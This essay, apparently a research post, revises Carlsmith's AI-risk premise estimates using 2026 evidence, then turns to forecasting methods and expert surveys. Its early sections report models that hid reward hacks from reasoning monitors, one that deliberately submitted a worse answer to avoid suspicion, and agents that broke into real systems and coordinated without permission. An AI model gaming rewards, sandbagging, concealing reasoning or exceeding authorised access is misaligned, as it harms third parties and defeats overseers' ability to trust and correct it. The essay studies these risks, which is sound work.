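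However, the written reasoning is incomplete, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned. Højmark and colleagues report that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded, even though neither its instructions nor its reasoning mentioned grading. An Anthropic Mythos model that had gained access to the correct answers deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reader could catch this attempt because the model wrote down its reason.

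Training can make such admissions rarer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn reward without properly completing the task. The run was small and produced no model that Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

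If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating slightly less. In a similar run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned hacks about as often throughout. This suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the model to leave more hacks unmentioned.

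This run is a small, real example of the superficial fixes that Carlsmith worried about. But it also supports some optimism. Google noticed the effect, explained it publicly and gives it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. Even at the end of the run, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks. Readable reasoning is an advantage over AI systems like AlphaGo, as long as developers protect it and their competitors do the same.

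Developers may not know how well they are protecting it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what appears in its reasoning better than any other current model, but that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for it did not exist yet.

### What METR's review says about alignment

Anthropic's August 2026 report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Its evidence included experience with earlier models, an examination of how it trained the new ones, and tests of their behaviour. Together these make a strong argument only if they don't all share the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledged one possible shared weakness, which is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

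Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

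The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was also limited, because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and because Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing.

Why the risk is low matters more to Carlsmith's argument than how low it is. Alignment Difficulty assumes that APS systems are possible, so a model that is safe because it isn't capable enough is little evidence for giving that premise a low probability. That source of safety may also be disappearing. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

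Højmark and colleagues mention that METR had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. More recent evidence looks better. According to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), a report had found by December that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better alignment would reduce cheating, but reward-seekers would also cheat less once graders had become better at catching them. Less cheating where models had good reason to think that nobody was checking would be much stronger evidence of alignment.

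Together, these findings justify a moderate increase in the probability of Alignment Difficulty, perhaps to 50% for someone who started at Carlsmith's 40%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's tenfold reduction is hard to defend now that developers train the underlying models to earn reward. But the evidence for reward-seeking doesn't support an estimate near certainty, because it comes mainly from models without safety training and concerns the pursuit of good scores rather than power.

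### High-Impact Failures: a warning and the response to it

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents had communicated with one another without permission and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

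Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In all four, Anthropic's testing partner had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. The model may therefore have believed that its targets were imaginary. That excuse is weaker for the UK AISI exercise, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

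None of these incidents caused close to the trillion dollars of damage that High-Impact Failures requires. They also happened during tests, while the premise concerns systems in use. But Carlsmith's threshold covers the total damage from all failures by 2070. A trillion dollars over 44 years is about $23 billion a year, so many moderately expensive failures could reach the threshold without any single disaster.

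The incidents are evidence both for and against this premise. They show that capable agents sometimes take harmful actions that nobody asked for, which makes damaging failures more likely. But they also came early and did fairly little damage, which gives people a chance to correct the problem.

A clear warning could narrow the gap between Kokotajlo's 90% for this premise and the anonymous software engineer's 10%. Suppose Kokotajlo had assumed a 25% chance of a clear warning and a 40% chance that people would correct the problem after one, which together give a 10% chance of avoiding the failures. A clear warning would raise that chance to 40% and lower Kokotajlo's estimate for the premise to 60%. If the engineer had given 95% to both steps, the same warning would lower the engineer's estimate to 5%. The gap would shrink from 80 points to 55, and the remaining gap would come from disagreement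 about how people respond to warnings.

Governments and companies have responded. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. OpenAI has started a pilot in which Apollo Research evaluates OpenAI's models from inside the company, and Apollo's chief executive has spoken about misaligned AI in the US Senate. In November, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in.

Anthropic's search for other incidents shows the strengths and limits of this kind of correction. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three incidents. It later found that it had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found nothing else as serious. Anthropic notified everyone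 affected, but one break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Most of these measures improve detection or restrict what agents can reach, so they don't show that developers can change agents' tendency to go beyond instructions. Companies also had little reason to resist them, because isolating tests better is inexpensive and helps prevent embarrassing break-ins. The response to the July incident provides little evidence about the harder case for Carlsmith's premise, in which heeding a warning would mean delaying a profitable product.

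Obvious failures are also the easiest to correct. Hadshar pointed out that a badly specified goal can cause large-scale harm only if it differs greatly from what people intended but is subtle enough that they still deploy the system in important settings. If developers fix the failures they notice, the remaining ones will tend to be harder to see, like the unmentioned hacks in Google's training run.

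The events of 2026 therefore give someone who already expected warning shots, as Carlsmith did, little reason to change their probability for High-Impact Failures much. People should lower it if they doubted that warnings would come, and raise it if they doubted that agents would misbehave without being told to.

### Disempowerment and Catastrophe

When Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023, there were no public examples of misaligned AI systems seeking power. The agents of 2026 have at least gained unauthorised access to computers. This is a small form of power, which the agents seem to have sought for a narrow purpose. It is far less than keeping control of the world against human opposition.

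Coordination is the more important development for Disempowerment. Aschenbrenner gave this premise 20% because he thought people could correct most failures, unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems deceived people together for a long time. He expected competing AI systems, strong computer security and control over computing power to help. But a company may run thousands of copies of one model, and the copies are likely to share its faults. In July, copies of OpenAI's models worked together without anyone planning it. The incident makes it harder to assume that separate agents will check one another, although the copies did not keep up a long deception.

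The same technology also strengthens the defence. No team of people could have read the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggested a similar use, in which AI systems monitor other agents' written plans. But the method depends on the monitor being honest, and if a company uses one copy of its model to check another, both may miss the same problems. These considerations point in opposite directions, and the evidence for each comes from systems far too weak to disempower humanity. Someone who, like Aschenbrenner, relied on different AI systems behaving independently can reasonably raise their estimate for Disempowerment slightly, but Carlsmith's 40% can stay about the same.

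Evidence from language-model agents hardly changes the premise that humans losing control to AI would be a catastrophe, because that is mostly an ethical question. Experiments on today's agents can't settle how much human control matters in itself, or whether a future run by AI could be good.

Language-model agents could matter a little to people who think this premise depends on what the AI values. Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, partly because he expected AI systems that escaped correction to have values only slightly different from human ones, or possibly better. Language models learn from human writing, which somewhat supports that expectation. Reward-seeking counts against it, since a world arranged to produce high scores might contain very little that anyone values. Carlsmith was already at 95%, so raising his estimate to 100% would increase his conditional risk by only about a twentieth.

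With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, raising Incentives to 95% and Alignment Difficulty to 50% would increase the conditional risk from 7.9% to 11.7%. If effective responses to early incidents also lowered High-Impact Failures from 65% to 45%, the conditional risk would be 8.1%. The table shows the changes that the evidence supports for someone who started with Carlsmith's estimates.

| Later premise | Direction | Strength of the evidence | Source of the change |
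|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Up | Strong, but Carlsmith's 80% leaves little room to rise | Companies sell planning agents and use them in their own research |
| Alignment Difficulty | Up | Moderate | Reinforcement learning can teach models to please graders, and penalties can hide it; plain-language instructions and readable reasoning partly offset this |
| High-Impact Failures | Unclear | Weak | Agents have broken into real systems, but the damage was small and people responded |
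| Disempowerment | Little change, possibly up | Weak | Copies of a model can coordinate, but AI can also monitor other AI |
| Catastrophe | Almost no change | Very weak | The premise depends mainly on ethics |

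## Correcting conditional estimates that were misjudged in advance

A conditional estimate can be wrong from the start. Carlsmith had to imagine a world where people can build APS systems and want to when he gave High-Impact Failures 65% in 2021, and he may have imagined it inaccurately. A forecaster who notices such a mistake should change the later premises even without new evidence about alignment or disempowerment. People often notice these mistakes when their timelines shorten, because the situation they had to imagine seems nearer.

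### The argument from 92% confidence

In his May 2023 essay, Carlsmith described finding a mistake of this kind in his own estimates. He had put the overall risk at 5% and his first premise at 65%, which implied a risk of about 8% if the systems arrived. In effect, he was predicting that when he saw such systems, he would be, on average, about 92% confident that humanity would be fine. But when he pictured a machine that outstrips people in science, strategy and persuasion, then billions of such machines, then superintelligence, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. Since a probability today should equal the average of the probabilities a person expects to hold later, he concluded that 5% was too low.

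His worked example used GPT-6, which in 2023 was a name for some future model. Suppose you are 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". In advance, you put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, for an overall risk of 18%. But if you would put the risk at 50% after seeing that the model was scary smart, your estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

A bet shows what is wrong with staying at 18%. You agree now to sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, with the sale to go through only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. At 20%, the ticket is worth $20 in that case, so the price looks good. When the model arrives, you think the ticket is worth $50, and you have to sell it for $30. (The example ignores the problem of collecting the money.)

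When Carlsmith applied this to himself, he pictured systems that already exist in enormous numbers, but his first premise is only that someone could build them. His 8% also covers worlds where nobody has a strong incentive to do so. If we leave those worlds out, his premises imply a risk of 9.9%, or about 90% confidence in safety. The first premise also allows for systems much weaker than superintelligence. So some of the fear he expected to feel was a response to a more dangerous situation than the one his 8% described. The most vivid scenario is therefore a poor guide to the average one, though the 8% would still be too low if his fear of the weaker systems would also have matched a risk of, say, 25%.

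### Whether fear at close range is evidence

The argument depends on trusting a future reaction, and some reactions are unreliable. Carlsmith raised this objection himself, using the example of someone with a phobia of flying. This person knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they are in their seat, but they shouldn't raise it now to match.

He replied that it is a judgement call, and that he usually trusts his later self on questions about the future, who will have seen more. He also thought that some things are hard to take in from a distance even when you believe them. He would trust a soldier at the front to know what a casualty means, though a journalist may have the correct casualty figures for the war.

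Carlsmith had some evidence that his feelings lagged behind his beliefs. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet was still shaken when he first used the new ones. In 2022 a friend said that intelligent agents would soon be living in computer simulations, and Carlsmith agreed. A few months later he read about an experiment in which 25 artificial agents lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation too. He would have given a very high probability to seeing such an experiment sooner or later, so it should hardly have changed his view.

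Neither the phobia example nor the soldier example settles the question for AI. A nervous passenger learns nothing about the plane by boarding it, and airlines' long safety records are a much better guide than fear. Nobody has a record of how often advanced AI leads to catastrophe, and people who work with a system can learn things about it that they could not have known beforehand.

Fear is evidence of danger only to the extent that it would be less likely if the systems were safe. A passenger with a phobia of flying is frightened on every flight, so the fear is almost no evidence that a particular flight is dangerous. Suppose a forecaster starts with an 8% estimate of catastrophe, and would have a 90% chance of feeling very frightened if catastrophe were coming and an 80% chance if it weren't. Feeling that way should raise the estimate only to 8.9%. If the chance in the safe case were 30%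 instead, the same fear should raise it to about 21%.

People can also react less than they expected to. Carlsmith noted that a machine that beats people at chess turned out to show less than many had assumed, and that it is hard to feel that something is the great danger you had imagined when you are at home in familiar surroundings. He had argued that he should defer to a more frightened future self, and he accepted that he should also defer to a calmer one, because otherwise he would be counting only the reactions that supported his conclusion.

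But we should check whether calm is justified, just as we should with fear. Someone who stops worrying after using an AI agent every day for a year may have learned that it reliably does what they ask. Or they may just have got used to it, which would happen whether or not its successors were dangerous.

### The limit on foreseeable updates

Carlsmith's rule about foreseeable updates allows at most a 50% chance that a probability will later double, and at most a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. In general, if p is the estimate today and q the chance that it will later be at least x times as large, those cases alone add at least q × x × p to the average of the future estimates, which has to equal p. So

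q × x × p ≤ p, and therefore q ≤ 1/x

The limit is strictest for very small probabilities. Moving from 0.01% to 0.1% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it is a tenfold rise, and the person should have been at least 90% sure beforehand that it would never happen.

Carlsmith applied this to Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, or one in five million. An estimate of 0.2% would be 10,000 times higher, so Thorstad should give at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that raises his estimate that far. For 1%, the limit is one in 50,000. Shorter timelines can't justify such a large increase, because Thorstad already gave the first premise 75%, and becoming certain of it would raise his estimate only to about 0.00003%. If a reader who shares Thorstad's estimate tries an impressive new model and starts to feel that the risk might be 1%, either the model was evidence they should have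 given at most a one-in-50,000 chance of seeing, or their original estimate was too low.

The same reasoning applies to people who are waiting for a particular signal. Suppose someone puts the risk below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the argument, but would go above 1% if one published it. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, their estimate should already be above 0.1%. Similarly, a pessimist who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

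None of this shows that Thorstad is wrong, because a person can consistently hold a tiny probability and expect it to stay tiny. Thorstad has since called the figure "too generous", and is not convinced that anyone can sensibly estimate AI risk. Carlsmith suspected that this doubt about method was the larger disagreement, and the limit does not apply to someone who declines to give a probability.

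The rule is also meant for ideal reasoners, and people are not very good at assigning probabilities. Carlsmith imagined someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10^50, and then changes it to one in 10^40. The estimate has grown by a factor of ten billion without any new evidence, because the first number was careless, and the second may be careless too.

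When someone's estimates break such a limit, we can therefore tell that something went wrong, but not what. Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled soon after he published it, and by his rule he should have thought that less than 50% likely. He wasn't sure whether the evidence he had seen since then justified the change or whether he had simply been wrong in 2021. In such cases, he advises admitting the mistake and moving to the best current estimate, rather than keeping the new number low to make the old one look respectable.

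### The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith's mistake may have come partly from the form of his argument. In *the multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky warned against listing the stages that must come before an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying the probabilities into a small number. His main example was a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a chance of about 50%, and arrived at 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at about 75%.

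Yudkowsky blamed three habits: failing to imagine the earlier stages as true, avoiding extreme numbers, and overlooking other routes to the same outcome. The first two also worried Kokotajlo. The first is hard to avoid even for someone who knows about it. Imagining that Trump has won the early contests changes a forecaster's mind much less than watching him win them.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on a website of explanatory essays, gives a more careful account of Silver's mistake. A low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable, since many people were surprised. The likelier mistake was to think that even after Trump had passed four stages, his chance of passing each of the other two would still be no better than 50%. If Silver had kept 50% for each of the first four stages and used 75% for the last two together, his initial estimate would have been 4.7%, which is still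 low but more than twice his figure.

Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages will end up near 1 in 2^n whatever the subject, which is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Soares found it suspicious that Carlsmith's 5% fell between these figures. He thought later conditional probabilities should become extreme, because a world where the first surprising stages have already happened probably contains some force that makes the rest happen too.

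Soares also tried the experiment on himself. His three premises gave a 77% risk of catastrophe. When he quickly put numbers on Carlsmith's six, they multiplied to about 69%, even though he was on his guard. The extra stages lowered his estimate by about a tenth. This is only one person's rough attempt, but it suggests that splitting the argument into more stages explains very little of the gap between 77% and 5%. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about alignment and how competently people would respond.

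### What a single number hides

Estimating the conclusion directly would avoid misjudged conditional estimates, but a forecaster who doesn't separate the events the conclusion requires may miss how unlikely they are together. In a reply to Soares, Carlsmith gave the example of a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought the argument about AI also has at least two separate parts, since the AI has to arrive and people then have to fail to control it, and that even three premises were close to the minimum.

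Carlsmith sees the skill as dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If one underlying cause links several stages, it should be its own premise. For example, Trump's success in both the early and later contests depended on whether he was an unusually effective campaigner, so a forecaster could have asked about that directly.

AI risk has fewer links of this kind between its first premise and the later ones. Carlsmith saw no strong real-world connection between how soon AI arrives and how easy it is to align. The stages after a failure are more closely connected. He had some sympathy for Soares's view that AI able to cause a trillion dollars of damage would often be able to do far worse, and was thinking of revising his Disempowerment estimate for that reason. The comparison with Trump therefore better supports raising the Disempowerment estimate after a trillion-dollar failure than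 raising the Alignment Difficulty estimate now that the first premise looks secure.

Yudkowsky had criticised Jeff Kaufman for a long staged estimate about cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman answered that his probabilities were already conditional and that he knew of only one likely route to success. He wanted to see more examples of the method's use before anyone called it a fallacy. A reader replied that being careful isn't enough when there are about 30 stages. If the early stages went well, the reader argued, the best explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would change nearly all the later probabilities.

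The same dispute continues in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways humanity might escape and gave them probabilities of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, which left a 2.6% risk that all five would fail. The blogger pointed out that each number was explicitly conditional on the earlier escapes having failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

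Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying "conditional on the earlier stages" doesn't remove the danger. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a hundred years. A forecaster who knows nothing in particular about 2093 might think a 99% chance of survival sounds reasonable for that year. Using the same estimate for every year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century, although the forecaster never considered how surviving the first 67 years should affect their confidence about the next.

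Harms meant this as a warning about staged estimates, but it also supports the blogger's remark that the errors run both ways. Here the stages make catastrophe look more likely. The direction of the error depends on whether catastrophe or survival requires every stage. Soares therefore suggested also writing the argument for survival as a chain. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but objected that people might survive without all three, for instance if alignment is easy enough for a careless field to manage. If the two chains give a forecaster very different answers, at least one set of numbers needs more thought.

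### Telling a correction from a discovery

A forecaster whose conditional estimate has risen can ask whether they learned something or merely noticed an old mistake. Using the waterfall example, Carlsmith asks whether the evidence is surprising or looks a lot like the river you predicted. To answer honestly, the forecaster needs to have written down beforehand both their conditional risk and what they expected to see if the first premise were true.

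The question can be made exact. As before, let A be the first premise, H all the later premises together and E the new evidence. Then

P(H | A, E) ≤ P(H | A) / P(E | A)

If the forecaster thought an observation was 80% likely given the first premise, making that observation can multiply the conditional risk by at most 1/0.8, or 1.25. The risk rises that much only if catastrophe never happens without what was observed. Any larger increase has to be a correction of the original estimate.

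Carlsmith's published numbers allow a partial check. He gave 80% to strong incentives, so companies' eagerness to build agents can raise his conditional risk from 7.9% to at most 9.9%. He expected a good number of warning shots but gave no figure. If he would have put their probability at 80%, the break-ins of 2026 also couldn't raise the risk by more than a quarter, and might lower it. Early arrival could in principle have a larger effect. His numbers implied only about a 31% chance that APS systems would come by 2030, given that they come by 2070, so arrival by 2030 could multiply the risk by as much as 3.25. The actual increase would be much smaller unless nearly all the risk came from cases where the systems arrive that early.

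The test works only for observations described at a sensible level of detail. Nobody in 2021 would have given much chance to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the formula would permit an enormous update, even though the exact company and month are almost irrelevant to whether humanity will lose control. The forecaster should instead have estimated the probability that an agent breaks into a real company's computers during a test.

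Suppose someone wrote down a conditional estimate of 8%, has seen only what they expected, and now thinks 20% is right. The lack of surprises doesn't show that the correction is unjustified. Their first estimate may have been careless, or fear may be driving the new one, and they will have to examine their reasons to find out. But they can't credit the increase to AI progress, because they could have made the same correction in 2021 by thinking harder. Having made it once, they have no reason to make it again when the next model arrives on schedule.

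## Whether forecasters who expected AI sooner also raised their risk estimates

Surveys can help check whether people who shorten their timelines also come to see AI as more dangerous. Ideally, researchers would ask the same people for an arrival date and a conditional risk, then ask again after their timelines had changed. Nobody seems to have published such a survey, but several groups have answered similar questions before and after large advances in AI.

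### AI researchers changed the date but not the 5%

AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2017 survey that Carlsmith used, has repeated it several times. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the first survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Nearly all of that change came after the 2022 survey, which gave a median of 2060. The date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the fourteen months between those two surveys.

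AI Impacts also asked researchers to suppose that such machines exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. This question assumes the machines exist, so it resembles Carlsmith's conditional risk, although it has no deadline and covers disasters other than losing control of AI. We would expect a stable answer if the news of 2023 changed researchers' views about when AI would arrive but not about how dangerous it would be.

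However, the two surveys mostly reached different people. According to AI Impacts, the number of participants grew from about 700, recruited through two academic conferences, to 2,778 from six publication venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions hardly changed. But if the newcomers were less worried, their answers could have hidden growing worry among the original participants.

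The median can also hide changes in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023 the median answer for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of the researchers a different question, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to this question was also 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. If the mean can differ this much while the median stays at 5%, many researchers could have changed their answers between 2022 and 2023 without moving the median. In the journal version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

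AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and promised in its *FAQ* to publish the results soon. Katja Grace made the same promise in July 2025, replying to AlexChalk (2025), who was looking for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* A few of the forecasts have since appeared, including the one about Millennium Prize problems, but the risk estimates apparently have not. The published series of risk estimates therefore ends before reasoning models and capable agents. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. That suggests serious concern, but a researcher could favour slowing down whether they put the risk at 5% or 50%.

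### Superforecasters and experts in 2022 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI catastrophes in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked again in May and June 2026, this time surveying its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters who answer new questions roughly every month. Both times, it defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This differs from Carlsmith's catastrophe because AI could disempower people without killing them, and people could use AI to kill without losing control of it.

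The table's 2022 figures come from two accounts of the tournament, one on AI risk by the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar and one on timelines, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* The experts' 2026 medians come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The institute's summary of the 2026 results gives no catastrophe medians for superforecasters, so the table uses those quoted in an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

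| Median forecast | 2022 tournament | 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters: AGI by about 2050 | 20.5% | 40% |
| Superforecasters: AGI by 2100 | 75% | 80% |
| Superforecasters: AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters: AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% |
| Superforecasters: AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% |
| AI experts: AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% |
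| AI experts: AI catastrophe by 2050 | 5% | 2% |
| AI experts: AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 5% |

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2047 if it comes this century. Together, these imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The experts also give 80%, with a 75% chance of arrival by 2065 if AGI comes this century. That implies about 60% by 2065, close to Carlsmith's 65% for APS systems by 2070, although the panel's definition of AGI is much more demanding than his definition of APS.

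For 2100, the superforecasters' probability of catastrophe rose roughly in proportion to their probability of AGI, by a factor of 1.13 compared with 1.07. For 2050, their probability of AGI about doubled. If AGI had seemed as dangerous as before, their probability of catastrophe should have risen to around 1.4%, but it rose only to 0.88%. These forecasts therefore show no sign that superforecasters who expect AGI sooner also think it more dangerous, and if anything, the risk they assigned conditional on AGI fell.

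The figures for 2030 show a tenfold rise, even though the later forecast covers about half as many years. But such small probabilities are hard to measure. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader noted that members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("one in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected the format to affect superforecasters less, but nobody had tested them.

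The comparison also has the same weakness as the one between the AI Impacts surveys. The 2022 question defined AGI by whether Nick Bostrom would say that it exists, and the 2026 question by whether most of the panel would. The respondents differ too, which matters most for the experts, so the fall of more than half in their medians for 2050 and 2100 doesn't show that AI experts have become less worried. Only 30 AI experts answered in 2022, and about 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that community tend to worry more about AI than other experts do.

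The panel was designed to avoid this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. In spring 2026 it repeated a question for the first time. In both 2025 and 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated AI's impact on society by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which places electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's estimates changed little, while 15% raised theirs by more than a level and 11% lowered theirs by more than a level.

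This is good evidence that the same people came to expect more from AI, but they could expect a larger impact without expecting more danger. The panel seems to have answered the catastrophe question only once. The forum post says the superforecasters' medians are higher than in earlier waves of the survey, but the comparison is probably with the 2022 tournament. Until the institute repeats the question, nobody can tell whether the people who raised their estimates of AI's impact also became more worried.

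The 2026 panel also counts against a simple link between early dates and high risk. Its superforecasters expect AGI three years sooner than its experts do, but their median risk of catastrophe by 2100 is about half as high. Their estimate for smaller disasters is higher than the experts'. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median superforecaster gives a 70% chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, while the median expert gives 62%. In 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters also took costly failures seriously but doubted that these would grow into disempowerment.

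### How the same people think faster progress would change the risk

Researchers can also ask forecasters how their risk estimates would change if AI progressed faster. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters who had put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225% raised it to 1% when told to assume AGI by 2070. AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

These increases don't require any change in conditional risk. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. If all the extinction risk they saw had come from AGI arriving by then, their risk estimate would have risen by a factor of 1/0.13, or 7.7, when they assumed it would arrive. The actual factor was 4.4, presumably because they also saw some risk from AGI after 2070 or from weaker AI.

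The 2026 panel's questions come closer to testing whether experts think early arrival itself is dangerous. The panel considered a slow-progress scenario for 2030, in which AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Experts' median risk of AI catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
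|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Some of the fivefold difference by 2100 must reflect doubt that AGI would arrive at all after slow progress, but this can hardly explain all of it. If AGI carried the same 10% risk whenever it arrived, and no other AI carried any, a 2% risk in the slow scenario would mean only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. To reach the panel's overall 80% chance of AGI by then, the experts would have to give the slow scenario a probability of 25% or less, even if AGI were certain in every other case. More likely, they also expect AGI to be more dangerous if it comes early. Their written explanations support this, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Part of the difference could still come from longer exposure, because AGI in 2030 would have 70 years to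 cause a catastrophe before 2100.

These answers allow a rough estimate of how much a change in timelines should matter to such an expert. Under the simplifying assumption that the slow and rapid scenarios are the only possibilities, an expert who raised the probability of rapid progress from 10% to 40% would raise their estimate of the risk by 2100 from 2.8% to 5.2%, which is nearly double but an increase of only 2.4 percentage points.

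AI models now make such forecasts too. In September 2026 the institute started publishing the median forecast of four leading models, which put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, compared with the experts' 2% and 5%. The institute also asked each model to assume that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, a higher level than its central estimate. Their risk forecast for 2030 then rose by a factor of 1.42. Models can repeat this exercise as often as needed, so it could eventually show in detail how risk forecasts change with AI capabilities. But the institute replaces older models as better ones appear, so some changes in the forecasts will come from using different models.

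### A single survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed people who work on AI safety and other existential risks ahead of the conference. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

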